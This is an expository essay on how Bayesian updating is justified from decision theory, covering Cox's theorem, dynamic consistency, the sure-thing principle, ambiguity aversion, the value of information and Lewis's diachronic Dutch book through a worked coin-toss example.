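# Deriving Bayesian Updating from Decision Theory, and Whether Learning Systems Would Arrive at It

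## Bayes' theorem, the updating rule, and what has to be proved

Bayesian updating is a method for revising degrees of belief when evidence arrives. A person who follows it starts with a probability for each possibility and, after learning something, moves to new probabilities that depend on the old ones in a fixed way. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763, and is now used in statistics, economics, robotics, medicine and cognitive science. It does not follow from the laws of probability alone, though many people who use it think it does. Those laws give us Bayes' theorem, which relates probabilities held at a single time, whereas the method relates the probabilities someone holds now to those they will hold later. Philosophers and decision theorists have offered several proofs that a rational agent should nevertheless update this way. A further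 question is whether systems that learn by training, or evolve by selection, would come to update this way on their own.

### States, credences and expected utility

A *state* is a description of how things might be, as detailed as the problem needs. Exactly one state is true. An *event* (philosophers more often write "proposition") is the set of states in which it is true.

We will use one example throughout. Someone is about to toss a coin twice. The coin lands heads with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, and nobody can tell which by looking. A state here specifies the coin's bias and the result of each toss, so there are eight states, and the event "the first toss lands heads" contains four of them.

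A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Bayesians hold that credences should be probabilities. In a finite case like this one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* puts the requirement, the credences in the states must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in an event must be the sum over its states. Suppose, then, a credence of 1/2 in each bias, and suppose that once the bias is fixed the tosses are independent. The credence that the coin is the 0.8 coin and lands heads twice is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The same multiplication fills in the rest:

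| Two tosses | Bias 0.8 | Bias 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| HT | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| TH | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| TT | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The *conditional probability* of A given B is the share of B's probability that falls on states where A is also true: P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is not zero. The first toss lands heads with probability 0.34 + 0.16 = 0.5, so the probability of a second head given a first is 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68. A first head makes a second more likely because it is evidence for the 0.8 coin, which tends to produce more heads, and not because the first toss affects the second.

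Decision theory adds acts to states and credences. A *utility function* assigns a number to each act in each state, measuring how much the agent values the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) defines the *expected utility* of an act as the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the credence in that state. The standard norm is never to choose an act when another has a higher expected utility. Suppose a ticket costs 60 pence and pays £1 if the second toss lands heads, and measure utility in pence, which is reasonable for sums this small. At a credence of 0.5 in a second head, buying the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60, a loss of 10 pence. At 0.68 it has an expected gain of 8 pence. So whether somebody who sees the first toss land heads should buy the ticket depends on whether their credence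 moves from 0.5 to 0.68.

### An identity and a rule

Bayes' theorem takes two lines to prove. By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) equals P(H | E) × P(E), and it also equals P(E | H) × P(H). Set the two equal, divide by P(E), and the result is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Let H be "the coin has bias 0.8" and E "the first toss lands heads". Then P(H | E) = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8. Everything in that calculation belongs to one probability function, the one in the table. Somebody could carry it out correctly without tossing the coin, learning whether E is true, or changing their credence in H.

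*Conditionalization* is a rule for changing credences over time. It requires that the new credence in A, after learning E, equal the old conditional probability of A given E. Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, writes this as P_new(A) = P_old(A | E), using two separate functions to make the passage of time explicit. The credences before the evidence are the *prior*, and those after it are the *posterior*. E must be everything the agent learned in the interval, and the plain rule also assumes that the agent becomes certain of E.

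The rule sets the credence in every state that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. When the first toss lands heads, the credences in the four states with a first tail go to zero. The other four (0.32, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.08) sum to 0.5, so each doubles. The credence in the 0.8 coin becomes 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, and the credence in a second head becomes 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

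To see what the rule adds to the theorem, suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo all start with the table above and see the first toss land heads. Ada conditionalizes. Ben becomes certain of the head but leaves his credence in each bias at 1/2, so he gives a second head 0.5. Cleo moves the wrong way, lowering her credence in the 0.8 coin to 0.2, so she gives a second head 0.32. Ben's new credences over the four surviving states are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. They are non-negative, sum to 1 and satisfy Bayes' theorem, and so do Cleo's. All three people satisfy every law of probability both before and after the toss, but those laws don't constrain how their credences at one time relate to their credences at another. Ian Hacking pressed this point in 1967.

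*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, an online essay on decision theory, describes Bayesian updating as a theorem that follows from the axioms of probability, then acknowledges that as an account of how beliefs change it enforces a further consistency across time. The second remark is the accurate one. This further consistency can't be the ordinary kind. In an early statement of the updating rule that Rescorla quotes, Frank Ramsey observed, before introducing the rule itself with the word "obviously", that some of a person's credences after an observation are bound to be inconsistent with those they had before, because learning something means changing credences in this way.

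There is an intuitive case for the scaling step. "Bias 0.8 and a first head" and "bias 0.2 and a first head" both entail the evidence, so the evidence doesn't favor either, and it seems that an agent who thought one of them four times as likely as the other should go on thinking so. Ben thinks he has left his opinion of the coin alone, but he has changed the ratio between those two possibilities from 4:1 to 1:1. This argument may well persuade Ben, but it will not persuade anyone who asks why an agent should preserve ratios rather than the credences in the two biases, since preserving the ratios among surviving states is the same thing as conditionalization. In *Justifying conditionalization*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) describe the challenge to Bayesians as finding the source of the rule's normative force.

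### What Cox's theorem derives

A famous result by the physicist Richard Cox can seem to have met the challenge already. Cox published it in a 1946 article, which he later described in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (Cox, 1961) as formulating axioms of probability and deriving the rules from them by Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The result is attractive because Cox does not assume at the outset that degrees of belief are probabilities, only that they are "plausibilities", real numbers attached to one proposition given another.

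The central step goes as follows. Suppose that the plausibility of "a and b", given background d, depends only on the plausibility of a given d and the plausibility of b given a and d. Call this dependence g. Now bring in a third proposition, c. Grouping the three as "(a and b) and c" or as "a and (b and c)" makes no difference to what they jointly assert, so the two ways of working out their plausibility must agree. As *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics (2008)* sets out the argument, g must therefore satisfy

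g(g(u, v), w) = g(u, g(v, w)).

Any suitably regular function that satisfies this equation is multiplication in disguise: one can rescale the plausibilities, without changing their order, so that g becomes an ordinary product. On the new scale

p(a and b | d) = p(a | d) × p(b | a and d),

which is the *product rule*. For the coin it gives 0.34 = 0.5 × 0.68. A companion argument about negation yields the sum rule, by which a proposition and its negation share a total of 1. Cox's own postulates were loose in places and later writers have tightened them; *The Cox Theorem*, for instance, proves both rules without assuming that plausibility is continuous or differentiable.

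Cox's theorem does not establish updating, even though it uses conditional plausibility from the start. *The Cox Theorem* describes its basic symbol as "the plausibility of A given that we know B". A person who comes to know B should adopt that plausibility if they are still using the same function. But Cox's argument only constrains the function's shape, and many different functions obey the product rule. Ben could use one of them before the toss and another after it, and satisfy Cox's axioms both times. Conditionalization requires him to keep the same function as he gains evidence, so a proof of conditionalization cannot assume that he does.

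Conditionalization follows if logic fixes a single correct function from evidence to credences, the same for every reasoner at every time. Each day's credences should then match what that function gives on that day's total evidence. But this argument depends entirely on the function being unique, which is a much stronger thesis than anything Cox proved.

### Planning to update, and updating

A second gap lies between intending to follow the rule and following it. Before the toss, Ada can list what she might learn, which is either that the first toss lands heads or that it lands tails. Exactly one of these must turn out true, so the list is an *evidence partition*. An *updating plan* is a function, fixed in advance, from each item on the list to the credences she will adopt if she learns it. The plan to conditionalize assigns the 0.8 coin a credence of 0.8 after a head and 0.2 after a tail.

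Most of the well-known proofs concern the plan for updating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the original accuracy arguments tried to show that a person who knows which partition the evidence will come from should plan to conditionalize on it. They did not try to show directly that a person who learns E must then conditionalize on E. Even the claim about planning can be read in two ways. On one reading, the prior is given and the plan must fit it. On the other, the prior and the plan must fit each other, and an agent whose prior and plan don't match could fix this by changing either.

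Ben might agree on Monday that Ada's plan is the best one available, adopt it sincerely, and still stay at 1/2 after seeing a head on Tuesday. Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, points out that the two most influential arguments for conditionalization need a separate premise to show that this is irrational. The premise is a principle of plan coherence, by which rational agents carry out the plans they made earlier. The principle is false in its crudest form. If every plan counts, the best one is to believe exactly the truths, which here means becoming certain of the 0.8 coin if that is what it is, and of the 0.2 coin otherwise. Nobody is irrational for failing to do that. The principle therefore has to cover only plans whose conditions the agent is in a position to act on. Zendejas Medina shows that there is more than one way to set this limit, and that the results differ when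 people can be unsure what their own evidence is. The coin example doesn't allow that uncertainty, so the difference doesn't show up there.

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, goes further and argues that conditionalizing is a bad plan, though a good disposition. On this view, we judge a plan by the results of carrying it out, and a plan about what to believe by the accuracy of the resulting beliefs. Planners may therefore take into account whatever will be true if they carry out the plan, including the fact that they will then hold the belief in question.

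In Horowitz's example, a friend at a pet shop is choosing among a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. The friend likes you to be right and is uncannily good at matching the choice to what you believe. If you have no view about a salamander's colour, the friend will flip a coin. You learn that the pet is a salamander. Equal credences in red and spotted seem reasonable, yet a plan to be certain of red guarantees that you will be right.

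Horowitz takes this as a reason to defend the rule as a disposition rather than as a plan. A disposition to conditionalize can be judged from outside, by whether a person responds only to what they have learned, and in a way that fits their earlier conditional credences. Horowitz allows that this defence is only a sketch. The pet shop case also depends on a friend who makes beliefs come true, whereas Ada's credences don't affect how her coin lands. Still, the case shows that "conditionalizing is the best plan" rests on assumptions about how plans, beliefs and outcomes are related, so each proof has to be read with those assumptions in mind.

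There are four main ways to derive the updating rule. The first has the agent choose a complete plan by expected utility before the evidence arrives, and then requires its later choice to follow that plan. The second, due to David Lewis, shows that a bookmaker who knows an agent will depart from the rule can offer it bets that are each acceptable at the time but together lose money whatever the outcome. The third, due to Greaves and Wallace, uses accuracy instead of money and proves that the plan to conditionalize has the highest expected accuracy, calculated from the prior. The fourth starts from behaviour rather than a prior. If no alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, then under certain conditions there is a prior that would make sense of that behaviour.

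### Two senses of rediscovery

A learning system that has never encountered the updating rule or its proofs could "rediscover" Bayesian updating in two senses. It might come to behave as the rule requires, assigning probability 0.68 to a second head after seeing a first. Or it might formulate the rule and find a justification for it, like those given in the proofs.

A very simple mechanism can produce the behaviour. With this coin, each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 bias by four and each tail divides them by four, so the right forecast depends only on how many more heads than tails there have been. A device that kept that one tally and looked up the answer in a table would match Ada's forecasts after any sequence of tosses, however long. It would contain no identifiable hypotheses about the coin and no theory of rational belief. Conversely, a statistician who can recite all four proofs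 may still misjudge a coin when there is no time to do the calculation.

Predictions about artificial systems do not always specify which achievement they concern. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* predicts that many designs for artificial general intelligence will discover Bayesian reasoning and apply it "consciously", because doing so will often be tractable, but adds that this does not imply that such systems will have a Bayesian engine at their core. Explicit use of the rule goes beyond what the tally device does, but it falls short of a justification. Ramsey stated the rule explicitly and called it obvious some decades before Lewis gave a betting argument for it.

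## Deriving the rule from sticking to the best advance plan

Economists usually defend Bayesian updating by appealing to dynamic consistency, the requirement that an agent's choice after the evidence arrives match its best advance plan. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call this the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Finding the best plan is arithmetic, and nearly all the controversy is about the requirement to follow it later.

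### How the sum splits

An agent is going to learn exactly one member of an evidence partition E₁, …, Eₙ and will then choose an act. A plan f names an act f(Eᵢ) for each piece of evidence. Grouping the states by the evidence they would produce, its expected utility by the prior P is

EU(f) = Σᵢ Σ(s in Eᵢ) P(s) × u(f(Eᵢ), s).

For a state s in Eᵢ, P(s) equals P(Eᵢ) × P(s | Eᵢ), so

EU(f) = Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) × [ Σ(s in Eᵢ) P(s | Eᵢ) × u(f(Eᵢ), s) ].

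Each bracket contains only one of the plan's choices, so changing the planned act for E₂ leaves the bracket for E₁ unchanged. Since each P(Eᵢ) is positive, the agent can therefore maximise the total by maximising each bracket separately. Each bracket is the expected utility of an act, calculated from the probabilities conditional on Eᵢ. So the best plan is to take, after each Eᵢ, the act with the highest expected utility under those conditional probabilities.

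Take a ticket that costs c and pays 1 if the second toss lands heads. Planning to buy it after a first head adds 0.34 × (1 − c) − 0.16 × c to the plan's value, which simplifies to 0.34 − 0.5c. This is positive exactly when c is below 0.68. At the earlier price of 60 pence for a £1 prize, there are four plans, with these values in pence:

| Plan | Contribution of a first head | Contribution of a first tail | Total |
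|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy after a head only | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Buy after a tail only | 0 | −14 | −14 |
| Buy either way | +4 | −14 | −10 |

Dynamic consistency requires Ada to carry out her best plan, which is to buy after a head, so when she sees a head she buys. If she still maximises expected utility, with some credence q in a second head, she will buy at any price below q and refuse at any price above it. Her choices match the best plan at every price only if q is 0.68. Bets on other events determine the rest of her credences in the same way. Ben, who stays at 0.5, refuses every ticket priced between 0.5 and 0.68, though the best plan by his own prior was to buy them.

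The argument assumes that the agent has a single probability function and unchanged utilities after learning, and then determines which function it must be. Epstein and Schneider (2003) describe it as well known that expected-utility preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Hanany and Klibanoff prove a version in which dynamic consistency requires the agent to stick to the plan it chose, but not to preserve its whole ranking of plans. Bayes' rule is still the only update rule that qualifies, provided the updated credences don't depend on which options were available.

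### Separability and the sure-thing principle

The sum splits because of *separability across evidence*, which means that the payoff of acting on one observation does not depend on what the agent would do after another. If a seller set the price after a head by predicting whether Ada would have bought after a tail, her choice for tails would appear in the bracket for heads, and she could no longer maximise the brackets one at a time. Besides this property of the situation, the derivation assumes that the agent values a plan by adding up contributions from different states. A postulate in the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms for expected utility, which remain the standard ones, supplies this assumption.

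Savage introduced the *sure-thing principle* with a story, quoted in Baccelli and Hartmann's *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2023), about a businessman deciding whether to buy some property before a presidential election. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he concludes that he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage left the principle informal because an exact statement would have required undefined terms about knowledge. He relied instead on formal postulates, and the important one here is P2. It applies to two acts that differ only if E occurs and give the same result as each other if it doesn't. P2 requires that the agent's preference between them stay the same whatever that shared result is. If Ada prefers one bet on the second toss to another when both pay nothing after a first tail,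 she must still prefer it when both pay £1,000 after a first tail. Baccelli and Hartmann show that, for an agent with complete and transitive preferences, P2 is equivalent to a formal version of the businessman's case-by-case reasoning.

P2 also lets us define *conditional preference*. An agent prefers f to g given E if it prefers "f if E, h otherwise" to "g if E, h otherwise", and P2 guarantees that the choice of h makes no difference. For an expected-utility maximiser, the contributions of h cancel, leaving only the comparison between f and g when E holds. Its conditional preferences therefore rank f and g by their expected utilities under its probabilities conditional on E. But the agent holds all these preferences at a single time, just as Bayes' theorem relates probabilities held at a single time. Ben can have all of Savage's conditional preferences before the toss and still act on different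 ones afterwards.

The remaining postulates are less central to updating. Preferences are complete and transitive (P1). The agent ranks outcomes the same way whichever event they depend on (P3), and its preference for betting on one event over another doesn't depend on the prize (P4). It prefers at least one outcome to another (P5), and a continuity condition ensures that the states can be divided finely enough to measure its credences (P6). Savage proved that an agent that satisfies all six postulates, choosing among acts with finitely many possible outcomes, behaves as if it maximises expected utility under some probability function.

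### Deriving expected utility and updating together

The derivation so far assumes expected utility. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, avoids this by deriving expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms on the agent's preferences before and after learning. As Hanany and Klibanoff summarise them, results of this type combine dynamic consistency with consequentialism, reduction and some standard background axioms. In work on updating, *consequentialism* means that once the agent has learned E, its choices ignore what would have happened had E been false. *Reduction* means that the agent cares only about which outcome it gets in which state, not about how its decisions are spread over time.

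These conditions imply P2. Suppose an agent prefers "f if E, h otherwise" to "g if E, h otherwise". By dynamic consistency, it will still prefer f to g when it learns E. By consequentialism, that later preference would be the same if h had been some other act, h′. Dynamic consistency, applied in reverse, then implies that the agent already preferred "f if E, h′ otherwise" to "g if E, h′ otherwise", as P2 requires.

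Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, keep all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle (P2) and add dynamic consistency. According to Wang's (2003) summary in *Conditional preferences and updating*, these axioms imply that the updating rule must be Bayesian. Their strong version of dynamic consistency requires that, after learning E, the agent rank any two acts as it would have ranked them in advance, with the original plan filled in for the case where E is false. Later preferences may thus depend on the plan, so the theorem doesn't presuppose consequentialism. It concludes that the agent's beliefs take the form of a single probability function, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule, but not that the agent maximises expected utility. Rejecting expected utility because P2 seems too strong is therefore not enough to avoid Bayesian updating.

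Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, reaches a similar conclusion using decision trees, branching diagrams in which some forks are choices, some are chance events with known probabilities and some reveal an unknown state. Hammond requires an agent to behave in any subtree as it would if the subtree were the whole problem. The consequences it chooses must also depend only on which consequences are available, not on the shape of the tree. (Hammond calls this second requirement "consequentialism", a wider use of the word than the one above.) Together these requirements imply a preference ordering that obeys a form of the sure-thing principle, and adding continuity yields expected utility. Choosing a whole plan at the root and choosing step by step can be drawn as two trees with the same available consequences, so the second requirement means the agent must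 choose the same consequences in both. Anyone who doubts that an agent is bound by its earlier plan will want to question that requirement first.

### What gives way under ambiguity

P2 is also the axiom that people most famously violate. Daniel Ellsberg showed how in 1961, and Hanany and Klibanoff turn his example into a problem about updating. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. In the first problem, you can bet on black or on red, for a prize of 1. In the second, yellow also wins the prize, so you can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow". People typically choose black in the first problem and "red or yellow" in the second, because they prefer bets with known odds, a preference called *ambiguity aversion*. This pattern violates P2, because the two problems differ only in what yellow pays, and within each problem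 yellow pays the same on both bets.

A common model gives such a person a set of priors instead of one and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff across the set. Suppose the probability of black is 1/3 in every prior, while that of red ranges from 1/4 to 5/12, or 30 to 50 balls. Black is then worth 1/3 and red 1/4, while "red or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "black or yellow" 7/12, so the model reproduces the typical choices.

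Now the bettor learns, before choosing, that the ball is not yellow. If they conditionalize every prior in the set, the probability of black lies between 4/9 and 4/7. At worst, a bet on black is then worth 4/9 and a bet on red 3/7, so black is the better bet in both problems. But the best plan prescribed black in the first problem and red in the second, so the bettor departs from it in the second. No other way of updating the set would match the plan in both problems as long as the bettor ignores what yellow would have paid, because both offer the same pair of bets once yellow is excluded. A bettor with such preferences must therefore give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Hill (2020) disagrees, arguing that standard treatments formalize dynamic consistency incorrectly and that the conflict disappears once this is corrected.

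Restricting the priors is a partial solution. Epstein and Schneider require dynamic consistency only for a fixed sequence of possible observations, and only for sets of priors that are *rectangular*, which means that any probability the set allows for the evidence can be paired with any conditional distribution it allows given the evidence. For such sets, conditionalizing every prior is dynamically consistent. But in the urn example, a rectangular set must include priors that the bettor knows are wrong. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 7/12 to 3/4, and pairing each value with each conditional probability of black gives black a range of probabilities from 7/27 to 3/7. The bettor must then act as though anywhere from about 31 to 51 balls might be black, even though they know that there are 40. With this larger set, "red or yellow" is worth 4/7, less than the 7/12 for "black or yellow",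 so the bettor no longer shows the typical pattern.

Hanany and Klibanoff keep both the pattern and the plan, and drop consequentialism. Their rules conditionalize only some of the priors, and which ones depends on the problem. In the first problem the bettor may keep those that put black between 1/2 and 4/7, and in the second those that put it between 4/9 and 1/2. An updated belief of 1/2 would fit both ranges, but no single belief would work for both problems if the bettor could also take a sure 19/36 whenever the ball is not yellow. The best plans would not change, but sticking to them would require black to be at least 19/36 in the first problem and at most 17/36 in the second. Two people with the same priors and the same evidence would have to hold different credences about the same ball because they had been offered different bets, which makes it hard to read those credences as beliefs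 about the urn. Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2008) extends the approach to several other models of ambiguity aversion and defends it on practical grounds, as the kind of rule an agent would want if it were adopting one in advance.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI alignment research about learning with sets of probability distributions, also has an updating rule that preserves the advance plan. The rule keeps every prior. For each one, it retains the weights on the surviving states, without rescaling them prior by prior, and adds a constant equal to the expected payoff from the states now excluded. In the second problem, a prior that gives red probability r leaves a weight of 1/3 on black, a weight of r on red, and a constant of 2/3 − r for the prize that yellow would have paid. Betting on black is then worth 1 − r, which is 7/12 at worst, and betting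 on red is worth 2/3 whatever r is, so the bettor chooses red, as planned. In the first problem, yellow would have paid nothing, so the constant is zero. Betting on black is worth 1/3 and betting on red is worth 1/4 at worst, so the bettor chooses black. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. This rule also gives up consequentialism, because it includes a separate term, the constant, for what would have happened had the evidence been different.

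A bettor may instead keep consequentialism and accept that their later choices will depart from the plan they would now like to follow. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) gives a foundation for this approach, known as consistent planning, in which the agent predicts its own future choices and treats them as constraints. In the second urn problem, such a bettor has a reason to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. They will switch to black if told that it is not, so being told lowers the value of their bets from 2/3 to 7/12, and they would give up as much as a twelfth of the prize not to know.

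### When more information never hurts

That could not happen to Ada, because I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility and expects to conditionalize never loses, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before deciding. This follows almost directly from the split sum. Deciding without looking is equivalent to following a plan that prescribes the same act after every observation, and the best plan overall must do at least as well as the best plan of that kind. It does strictly better when no single act is best after every observation. If Ada can't watch the first toss, she declines the 60-pence ticket and makes nothing. If she can watch, she expects to make 4 pence, so she should be willing to pay up to 4 pence to watch.

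Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, shows that for a broad class of preferences, a single agent always welcomes more information if and only if half of dynamic consistency holds. This half requires that if the agent would prefer one act to another after learning E, and the two acts have the same outcomes whenever E is false, then it already prefers the first act before learning E.

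Whether liking information makes an agent Bayesian is a harder question. Ben neither gains nor loses from watching the toss, since he refuses the ticket whatever he sees. Cleo does lose. If she updates as perversely after a tail as after a head, a first tail raises her credence in a second head to 0.68, and she buys a ticket worth minus 28 pence.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studies this with a bet that pays 20 if a hypothesis is true and loses 30 if it is false, so the bet is worth taking only at a credence above 3/5. The agent starts at 1/2. An agent that overreacts can do worse with evidence than with none. For example, if it moves to 5/8 on a signal that warrants only 9/16, it takes a bet it should turn down. An agent that underreacts, moving only half as far as it should, never does worse with some evidence than with none, but it can do worse with more evidence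 than with less. If a signal warrants either 0 or 3/4, the agent moves to 5/8 in the second case and rightly takes the bet, for an overall expected gain of 5. If a more informative signal splits the 3/4 case into 5/8 and 7/8 with equal chances, the agent moves only to 9/16 in the weaker case and turns down a bet it should accept. Its overall expected gain falls to about 4.6.

Whitmeyer's main theorem covers rules that distort the Bayesian posterior in a fixed way, whatever experiment produced it. Among these, Bayes' rule is the only one for which more information never hurts and strictly better information always helps in some decision. The second condition excludes people like Ben, whose opinion of the coin never changes. The theorem doesn't extend to every rule, and Whitmeyer constructs a non-Bayesian one outside this class that meets both conditions. Still, the theorem derives Bayes' rule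 from a property that most people would want their own updating to have, without assuming that they keep to a plan.

### Whether an earlier plan binds a later self

The algebra doesn't show why Ben's plan from before the toss should still matter once he has seen the head. The philosopher Brian Hedden has argued that it shouldn't. On his *time-slice* view, rationality requires only that your beliefs and actions make sense given your present mental state alone, so your past credences and plans don't directly constrain you.

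In an online essay, DiGiovanni applies the view to sequences of choices. You before the evidence and you after it are different decision-makers with the same values but different information, and neither decides the whole sequence. When the sequence turns out badly, each has still done what was best from their own perspective. One objection is that the later self should see that following the policy makes more money. DiGiovanni replies that this is true only according to the prior, a perspective the later self no longer holds, so the objection assumes what it needs to prove. Intending now to do something later doesn't oblige the later self to do it, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to comply.

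DiGiovanni's main target is updateless choice, in which an agent follows the policy that was best by the prior even where its updated credences favour another act. In those cases separability fails, and the plan and the posterior favour different acts. They favour the same act with Ada's ticket, so a time-slice theorist has no objection to what she does. But the theorist has no objection to what Ben does either, because refusing the ticket is best by his current credence, and the rule that he should do what is best from his present perspective doesn't determine what that credence should be. To fault him, the theorist has to claim that his present evidence, including his memory of how the coins work, supports 0.68 by itself. That is the much stronger thesis that there is a single correct function from evidence to credences. DiGiovanni does allow that an earlier self able to bind the later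 one should do so. The derivation therefore works as practical advice for an agent that can fix its own future responses in advance, without any premise that plans bind.

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, defends norms that apply across time. Schwarz takes conditionalization to govern the process by which one state of mind turns into another, and the earlier state matters because the process starts there. In Schwarz's view, time-slice theorists misread the rule as telling the later self to look up its old credences and adopt a revised version of them. On that reading, it would be unclear why the later self should privilege those credences over anybody else's. Schwarz imagines a creature stitched together from one-second segments of different rational people, in random order. Each segment is coherent, but we wouldn't recognise the whole as an agent, let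 alone a rational one. In a more ordinary case, you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out. You should believe that one apple is left, and Schwarz argues that this answer depends on an assumption about how your later state relates to your earlier one.

These examples make it hard to believe that rationality places no constraints on change. They don't show that the constraint is conditionalization, since Ben is no patchwork and would get the apples right. But Ben does violate a more specific principle of Schwarz's, that you should not revise a belief in response to information you rationally regarded beforehand as irrelevant to it. Before the first toss, Ben gives credence 0.8 to the proposition that it will land on whichever side the coin favours. Because the set-up is symmetrical, he regards "the first toss lands heads" as irrelevant to that proposition. After he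 sees a head, the proposition is true if and only if the coin is the 0.8 coin, to which he gives 1/2. His credence has therefore dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 in response to information he had regarded as irrelevant. A committed time-slice theorist will reject the principle because it refers to past credences, but it is much harder to dismiss than a forgotten plan. To satisfy it, Ben must move his credence in the 0.8 coin to exactly 0.8.

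## Deriving the rule from avoiding a sure loss

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent finds individually acceptable but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives credence 0.55 to the first toss landing heads and 0.55 to its landing tails. They would then consider 55 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, and for another that pays £1 on tails. Anyone who buys both spends £1.10 to receive exactly £1. Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti independently saw that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone whose credences break the laws of probability. No Dutch book can be made against credences that obey those laws, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits to separate 1955 papers by John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman.

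Ben's and Cleo's credences are probabilities both before and after the toss, so they are safe from a Dutch book at any one time. To exploit them, a bookmaker has to trade at both times. David Lewis worked out how to do this in a 1972 course handout. Teller (1973) first published the argument, in *Conditionalization and observation*, and credited it entirely to Lewis. Lewis's own text appeared as *Why conditionalize?* (1999).

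### A sure loss on the coin

Dan starts with the same credences as Ada. If the first toss lands heads, he plans to move to 0.60 for a second head, where conditionalization requires 0.68. A bookmaker who knows this makes three trades with him:

- Before the toss, Dan pays 68 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the second toss lands heads. The ticket is conditional on a first head, so if the first toss lands tails, Dan gets his money back.
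- Also before the toss, Dan pays 4 pence for a side bet that pays 8 pence if the first toss lands heads.
- If the first toss does land heads, Dan sells the ticket back for 60 pence.

| Trade (pence) | First toss heads | First toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the conditional ticket | −68 | 0 |
| Makes the side bet | +4 | −4 |
| Sells the ticket back | +60 | no trade |
| Total | −4 | −4 |

The second toss makes no difference, because Dan no longer holds the ticket by then. Each trade is fair by the credences he has when he makes it. The price of 68 pence follows from his credences before the first toss, since the conditional ticket is equivalent to two ordinary bets. One pays £1 if both tosses land heads and is worth 34 pence to him. The other is the refund, which pays 68 pence if the first toss lands tails and is also worth 34 pence to him.

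In general, the agent's sure loss is the gap between the old conditional probability and the planned credence, multiplied by the prior probability of the evidence. For Dan, that is 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, or 4 pence. Ben loses 9 pence if he plans to stay at 0.5, and Cleo loses 18 if she plans to move to 0.32. Against someone who plans to overreact, the bookmaker buys the conditional ticket before the toss and sells it back at the higher price afterwards. Lewis didn't include the side bet. Without it, Dan loses 8 pence after a head and nothing after a tail, so he risks a loss with no chance of gain. The side bet only spreads that loss over both results.

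No bookmaker can guarantee that Ada loses money. Brian Skyrms proved this in 1987, and *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) outlines the idea. If Ada would accept a bet after a first head, she would also accept it today, at the same price, as a bet conditional on a first head, and the payoffs would be identical. The bookmaker can therefore replace the whole strategy with bets made today. Each of these bets has an expected value of zero under Ada's prior, so their total expected value is also zero, whereas a set of bets that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value.

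Both results assume that the possible pieces of evidence form a finite partition and that each has a positive prior probability. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* shows that if the pieces of evidence overlap, even a conditionalizer can face a sure loss. The agent must become certain of the true member of the partition and learn nothing else, and the bookmaker must learn only that too. A bookmaker who had already seen the second toss could also take money from Ada, but she would lose because she lacked information, not because she was irrational. Lewis accepts that these are conditions for an idealized subject who never mistakes the evidence.

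### Why the bookmaker must know the plan

The bookmaker has to decide before the toss whether to sell Dan the conditional ticket or buy it from him, and the right choice depends on whether Dan will end up below 0.68 or above it. If the bookmaker sells at 68 pence and Dan then moves to 0.75, the bookmaker loses 7 pence buying the ticket back at 75. So no strategy guarantees a profit against someone who has no plan and settles on a new credence only after seeing the head, whatever that credence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this point to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. But the bookmaker can still guarantee a profit if Dan has no firm plan and merely gives some definite probability to moving to 0.60, because a further side bet can cover the case where he doesn't.

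Gilbert Harman and a Princeton student, D. Kaplan, put this objection to Lewis at the time. Lewis granted that it takes superior knowledge to exploit an agent who doesn't know their own plan, so the exploitation doesn't show that the agent is irrational. But he argued that being unable to tell how your beliefs would respond to a given course of experience is a different kind of irrationality. No Dutch book supports that reply, and it isn't obviously right. A juror can sensibly decline to say in advance what she would make of every possible piece of testimony. Skyrms concedes that Lewis's proof doesn't show that anyone must have an updating rule.

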